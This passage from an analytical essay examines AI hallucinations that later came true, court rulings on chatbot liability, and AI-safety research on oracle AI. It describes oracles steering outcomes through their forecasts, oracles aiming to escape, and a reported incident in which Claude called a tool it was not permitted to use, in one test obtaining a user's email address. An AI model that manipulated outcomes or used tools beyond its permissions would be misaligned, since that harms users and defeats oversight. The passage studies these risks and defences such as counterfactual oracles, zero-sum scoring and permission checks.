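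German courts have been stricter with companies. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled on a chatbot used by Aesthetify, which runs a medical practice's website. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which published the judgment, had sued over answers that called the company's directors specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, among other titles. Aesthetify had called the answers an oversight and said it had taken steps to fix the problem, but would not sign an undertaking to stop. According to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own commercial acts and banned them as unfair.

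Such an order makes a company change its chatbot to fit the facts. The Hamm ruling was not yet final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice (CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH*, 2026).

Dutch News' *Chatbots can’t replace human customer service staff* (2025) reports that the Dutch privacy and competition authorities told organisations to ensure that customer-service chatbots do not give misleading or incorrect information. The authorities also want companies to make clear when a customer is dealing with a chatbot.

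As of June 2026, DLA Piper (2026) knew of no similar decision in the United States. The nearest cases involved chatbots that allegedly practised medicine or law without a licence. A 2025 California law, AB 316, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada would probably fail in California too.

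A Munich court has considered false AI statements about other companies, a situation closer to Soundslice's. In LG München I (2026), it held that a search engine's AI overviews are the operator's own content, and that the operator is directly liable if they contain false claims that infringe a company's rights. A company in Germany might therefore be able to make an AI provider stop a false statement instead of changing its own product to match. But the ruling covers claims that violate a company's right to protect its reputation, and crediting a product with an extra feature may not violate that right.

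## Whether the cases match the self-fulfilling answers feared from oracle AI

Years before ChatGPT, AI safety researchers worried about oracle AI, a system that only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined this design as a way to limit what a superintelligent machine could do, and concluded that even an oracle would be hard to control. An oracle with no other contact with the world can still change it, because people act on its answers. In particular, it might give answers that come true because it gave them.

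Soundslice's importer looks like an early example of a self-fulfilling answer, since ChatGPT's false answer led Soundslice to build it. But the worry about oracle AI also includes an explanation of why the answers would come true, and that explanation may not fit this case.

### The argument

Some of this literature is about oracles that could use their answers to escape. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle has unlimited intelligence, that it gets its highest reward for escaping, and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. They chose these pessimistic assumptions because a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones.

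The worry about self-fulfilling answers doesn't require any goal of escaping, only a system that aims at accuracy:

1. People act on the system's answers, so the answers affect the world.
2. The system can model that effect.
3. Training, or a search through possible answers, favours answers that come true.
4. So if several answers would each come true once people heard them, the system may choose among them without regard to whether they are good for people.

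Forecasters are usually graded with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives them the best expected score for reporting an honest estimate. That guarantee can fail if the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank's chance of failing is 10% plus 80% of the probability an oracle announces. The oracle's penalty is the squared difference between its announced probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives.

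| Announced chance of failure | Resulting chance of failure | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Of the three forecasts, only 50% is self-consistent, and it scores worst because an event with even odds is the hardest to predict. Announcing 0% or 100% gives equally good scores, although the choice would matter a great deal to the depositors. Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* that proper scoring rules give higher expected scores when outcomes are closer to certain, and that the best-scoring forecast is often not self-consistent. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* therefore warns that grading an oracle on accuracy gives it an incentive to make the world more predictable, whether or not its answers exactly come true.

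Armstrong's post *Predicting perverse donors* shows that a self-confirming answer can be far from what would have happened without it. A donor has written a cheque for £1 million but first asks the recipient to predict the gift, and then gives one pound less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero. If the donor instead gives one pound more, up to a limit of £2 million, the only accurate prediction is £2 million. The amount on the original cheque makes no difference in either case.

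The post's more realistic example is a company that earns $100,000 a year. An AI system predicts that next year's profit will be zero. The owner assumes the prediction reflects some coming disaster and closes the company, so it earns nothing. If the system had predicted $10 million, the owner might have cancelled every safe project and put everything into the one gamble that could earn that much.

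Heitzig (2026) argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that a rule for choosing among self-consistent answers is dangerous because it gives the system a way to steer events. Heitzig does not object to influence itself, since people consult an oracle in order to be influenced. The paper proposes removing the choice by having the oracle report a set of values instead of picking one.

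### Objections and replies

Armstrong concedes in his post that predictions barely affect most outcomes. Donors usually have reasons for the amount they give, and when a prediction does change an outcome, as sometimes happens in politics, the outcome was usually close already. But he argues that a prediction can have a large effect by suggesting something nobody had thought of doing. Package names fit this argument well, because one person who sees an invented name can register it in minutes.

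It is less clear that a system could model its own effect. A simple program that continues sequences may not model people well enough to find an answer that would come true because it was given. Armstrong accepts this for many designs, but fears that a predictor could learn gradually. People already adjust their behaviour slightly in response to ordinary forecasts, so a predictor could learn which forecasts most reliably come true as a result, then progress to more manipulative ones. His argument assumes that the system learns from forecasts that people have read.

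A system might not need a detailed model of itself, either. AI safety researchers discussed this point after Abram Demski published a 2019 story about an imaginary prediction machine, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes a version of the machine that has no model of how it works but has learned that its predictions always seem to come true. It could then treat its own upcoming prediction of an event as evidence that the event would happen.

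The strongest objection is that the first stage of a language model's training can't directly reward it for changing the world. In this stage, developers train the model to continue existing text. If the next word on a stored web page is "not", the model scores well only by giving "not" a high probability, and nothing it outputs can alter the page.

Hudson lists four ways in which the incentive could arise anyway:

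- A model might search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score, either because developers built it to do so or because it learned to.
- Developers or markets might keep whichever models predict best, which would favour influential models even if no training step rewarded influence.
- A model trained on past events might keep aiming at accuracy after deployment, when it knows that it can affect the outcome.
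- Developers might produce powerful models by some method other than the usual step-by-step adjustment.

These mechanisms are possible, but Hudson does not claim to have found any of them in a chatbot. Competition between companies would also have little effect in a case like Soundslice's. Once the importer existed, any rival assistant that recommended it was right too, so ChatGPT gained no lasting advantage from having prompted Soundslice to build it.

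Developers train assistants on human raters' grades as well as on fixed text. But a rater who judges an answer within minutes cannot reward it for a feature that a company builds months later. Retraining on newly collected facts is closer to the feared case, since it can settle on a self-confirming answer without any search, as in the earlier hypothetical example of the missing feature.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat large language models as predictors of a world they observe only through text that people collect. They assume that training produces a *myopic* predictor, which makes each output the best prediction it can and never gives a worse answer now to make later ones easier. Such a predictor would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its forecasts, but it could still choose an answer that makes itself true, because doing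 so makes that same answer more accurate. Hubinger and colleagues also list other things a language model might be, including a loose collection of rules of thumb and an agent that maximises its long-run accuracy.

### Rewarding only answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle* removes the reward for influencing people. It works as follows:

1. Someone asks about a quantity that a machine can check later, such as a company's share price in three months.
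2. The oracle writes an answer.
3. A random process decides whether to erase the answer. It usually doesn't. The designers then shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards does anyone read what it wrote.
4. Occasionally the process does erase the answer. Nobody reads it, and an automatic system waits for the real result, grades the answer with a proper scoring rule and rewards the oracle.

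If F is the true value, o is the answer and S is the scoring rule, the reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the process erased the answer and 0 otherwise. Only unread answers earn anything, so the oracle scores best by always forecasting what would happen if nobody read its forecast. An answer that manipulated its readers would earn nothing.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people did see it, a company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from unread forecasts, and its error on them fell to zero.

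Its error in the other cases did not, because publishing a forecast changed the profit. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The self-confirming forecast for that company would have been 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The counterfactual oracle avoids pushing profits up that far, but its public forecasts don't match the profits that follow, and users have to remember that each forecast describes what would happen if nobody read it.

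The design has other limits. If the oracle is asked whether a medical treatment works, it learns nothing useful unless people test the treatment without seeing its answer. If its answer is erased, people must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first could then base its answer on how people would respond to the second. *problems with counterfactual oracles* also questions whether designers could rely on shutting down a sufficiently intelligent system, since it needs some time to think and might use that time to preserve itself elsewhere.

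### Setting predictors against each other

Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each action people might take in response. Each forecast already assumes a particular action, so it can't change the outcome by prompting that action. But the forecasts can still influence which action people choose, and only the forecast for the chosen action can be tested.

Hudson illustrates the problem with an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). Suppose a manager has two plans and wants to choose the one more likely to succeed. Plan 1 succeeds 50% of the time and Plan 2 succeeds 25% of the time. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a score closer to zero is better. If the predictor reports both probabilities honestly, the manager chooses Plan 1 and the predictor's expected score is −0.693. If it falsely reports that Plan 1 succeeds only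 20% of the time, the manager chooses Plan 2 and the expected score improves to −0.562, because Plan 2 usually fails and its result is therefore easier to predict.

Hudson's remedy uses at least two predictors:

1. Each predictor forecasts the result of every plan.
2. The manager considers the most favourable forecast for each plan and chooses the plan with the best one.
3. After the result, each predictor receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others.

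This rule is *zero-sum* because one predictor's gain is the others' loss. Here is the example with two predictors, X and Y.

| Reports about Plan 1 | Plan chosen | X's accuracy score | Y's accuracy score | X's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest (50%) | 1 | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| X reports 20%, Y is honest | 1 | −0.916 | −0.693 | −0.223 |
| Both report 20% | 2 | −0.562 | −0.562 | 0 |

A predictor no longer gains by steering the manager to the more predictable plan, because this raises both accuracy scores equally. It is also unstable for both predictors to mislead the manager, because either one could gain 0.223 by switching to an honest report, and the other would lose. Hudson proves that whenever no predictor can gain by changing its report alone, the manager chooses the best plan and the forecasts for that plan are honest. The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true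 probabilities.

Hudson also proves that, among rules that don't build in preferences about outcomes, only zero-sum scoring can give this guarantee. Incentives for honesty are therefore unlikely to arise by accident.

Hudson tested zero-sum training in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let the training reward models for influencing the user's decision. Without the zero-sum method, models became more accurate about the actions they steered the user towards but less accurate about actions overall, and the user's results stopped improving. With it, both the forecasts and the user's results kept improving. The method also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson acknowledges that it still needs testing in more complex settings, including with real data.

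### Comparing the argument with the cases

The documented cases support the claim that answers affect the world. Holovaty's company built an importer because of what ChatGPT told users, and Lanyado registered a package because models had recommended it.

Nothing in the cases suggests that a model foresaw these effects. Kalai and colleagues' explanation of hallucination is enough to account for the false claims, since a model that can't tell true claims from plausible false ones will produce some of each. ChatGPT could say that Soundslice had a common feature of notation software without predicting how its founder would react to a few screenshots a day.

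There is also no sign that training favoured claims likely to come true. People registered only about 1% of the names that Churilov's models invented, so if training selected for names that people would register, it was very ineffective. All five models also invented four names that only the Ember organisation can register, which makes those names less likely to come true. Without a comparison group, this evidence can't rule out a slight preference.

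Researchers could test for such a preference directly by asking a model about products and packages under two conditions, one where it is given good evidence that people will act on its answer and one where it is given good evidence that nobody will read it. If a larger share of its false claims in the first condition were ones that people could easily make true, that would be some evidence that the model took the effect of its answers into account.

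In the oracle argument, the system selects which self-consistent outcome occurs, but in these cases people did. Holovaty could have left the claim false by putting up a banner or doing nothing. Lanyado wanted to measure a security risk, and a slopsquatter would want other people's data or money. Their aims explain why they acted, whether or not the model had any.

The timing is also a poor match for the feared scenario. An oracle that seeks accuracy would gain from a self-fulfilling answer if the answer were graded after the world had changed, but anyone who had checked ChatGPT's claim when it was made would have marked it wrong.

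The cases suggest that not all of the argument's premises are necessary. A false answer can come true if people hear it and one of them has a reason to make it true, even if the system has no model of its influence and no incentive to use it. A system that had both and sought self-confirming answers would produce them more often than chance, and might find ones that serve nobody's interests.

### Whether the remedies would have prevented any case

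Removing an incentive to influence people changes nothing if the model didn't have one. An assistant trained as a counterfactual oracle could still have told musicians that Soundslice imported tablature, and they would still have read the answer. The grading step might have helped by penalising the false claim, but ordinary fact-checking would do that too, so hiding answers from readers would add little.

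Hiding answers could matter if developers train a model against a registry, because an attacker can make a wrong answer look right by uploading something under the invented name. Developers could reduce this risk by checking names that a new model produced before anyone outside the company used it. But Churilov's five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker could already have learned the same name from another company's assistant. This is much like Armstrong and O'Rourke's problem of the second oracle.

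They also describe a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which may choose only from a short list of answers that its designers believe to be safe, such as yes and no. The restriction is meant to keep the oracle from talking people into releasing it. They warn that this design suits some questions badly, especially those where the oracle can make an unlikely possibility likely just by naming it. Whether Soundslice can import tablature is a yes-or-no question, and a false "yes" would have been enough to send people there.

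Joint scoring would not have helped either. Nobody at Soundslice asked ChatGPT to predict the results of each possible product plan, and its users wanted to know what the site could already do. Competition rewards a model for accurately reporting the information it has, but two models that both treat the same nonexistent package as real would receive equal scores for the same mistake. The models needed more accurate information, or software to check their claims before anyone relied on them.

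### The invented tool call

In a harder case, the model's output took effect without anyone having to believe it. Developers give a model *tools*, which are functions that the surrounding software runs when the model writes a request with the function's name and inputs.

*The unauthorized tool call problem* (Czapla, 2026) describes an incident in solveit, a programming environment in which users choose which functions a model may use. Claude 4.5 requested a function called `add_msg`, which Czapla had not made available to it, and made up the inputs. A loaded module happened to contain a function of that name, so the software ran it. A new note appeared, and the model reported that it had added the message.

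Whether this counts as a hallucination that came true depends on the claim. The request implied that the function existed, which was already true, and that the model had permission to use it, which was false and stayed false. The note, however, did not exist until the model's output created it, and the model's report about it was then correct. The request was therefore a performative output in the causal sense, but not a self-fulfilling prophecy, since nobody believed a false claim and acted on it.

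It is also closer to Austin's original idea than the other cases, because writing the right words in the right form carried out the act. By his rules, a request made without authority should misfire, but the software ran it without checking for authority.

Czapla reproduced similar behaviour with other Claude models and, using more artificial examples, with Gemini and Grok. In one test, a Claude model allowed only to list GitHub issues called another function and obtained Czapla's email address. For the main demonstration, Czapla had to switch off a protection in his company's software. Adding an exclamation mark to one message was enough to make Claude Opus 4.6 refuse, and Czapla expects models to refuse such requests almost every time.

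The oracle argument applies better to tool calls than to Soundslice, although an agent that runs functions is no longer an oracle. The result of a tool call arrives within seconds, so training could reward a successful one. If developers rewarded an agent for finishing tasks in software that ran unlisted functions, they would also be rewarding it for guessing names that existed. Czapla reports no sign of this, and takes the frequent refusals as evidence that developers trained the models not to call a tool unless it is clearly available.

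Czapla's fix compares the requested name with the list of functions the model may use and blocks the request if the name isn't on it. Checking only that the function exists would not have stopped this request, just as checking that a package exists doesn't stop a user from installing an invented one that someone has registered. The permission check works regardless of why the model produced the name, so it would also protect against a model that had learned to guess.
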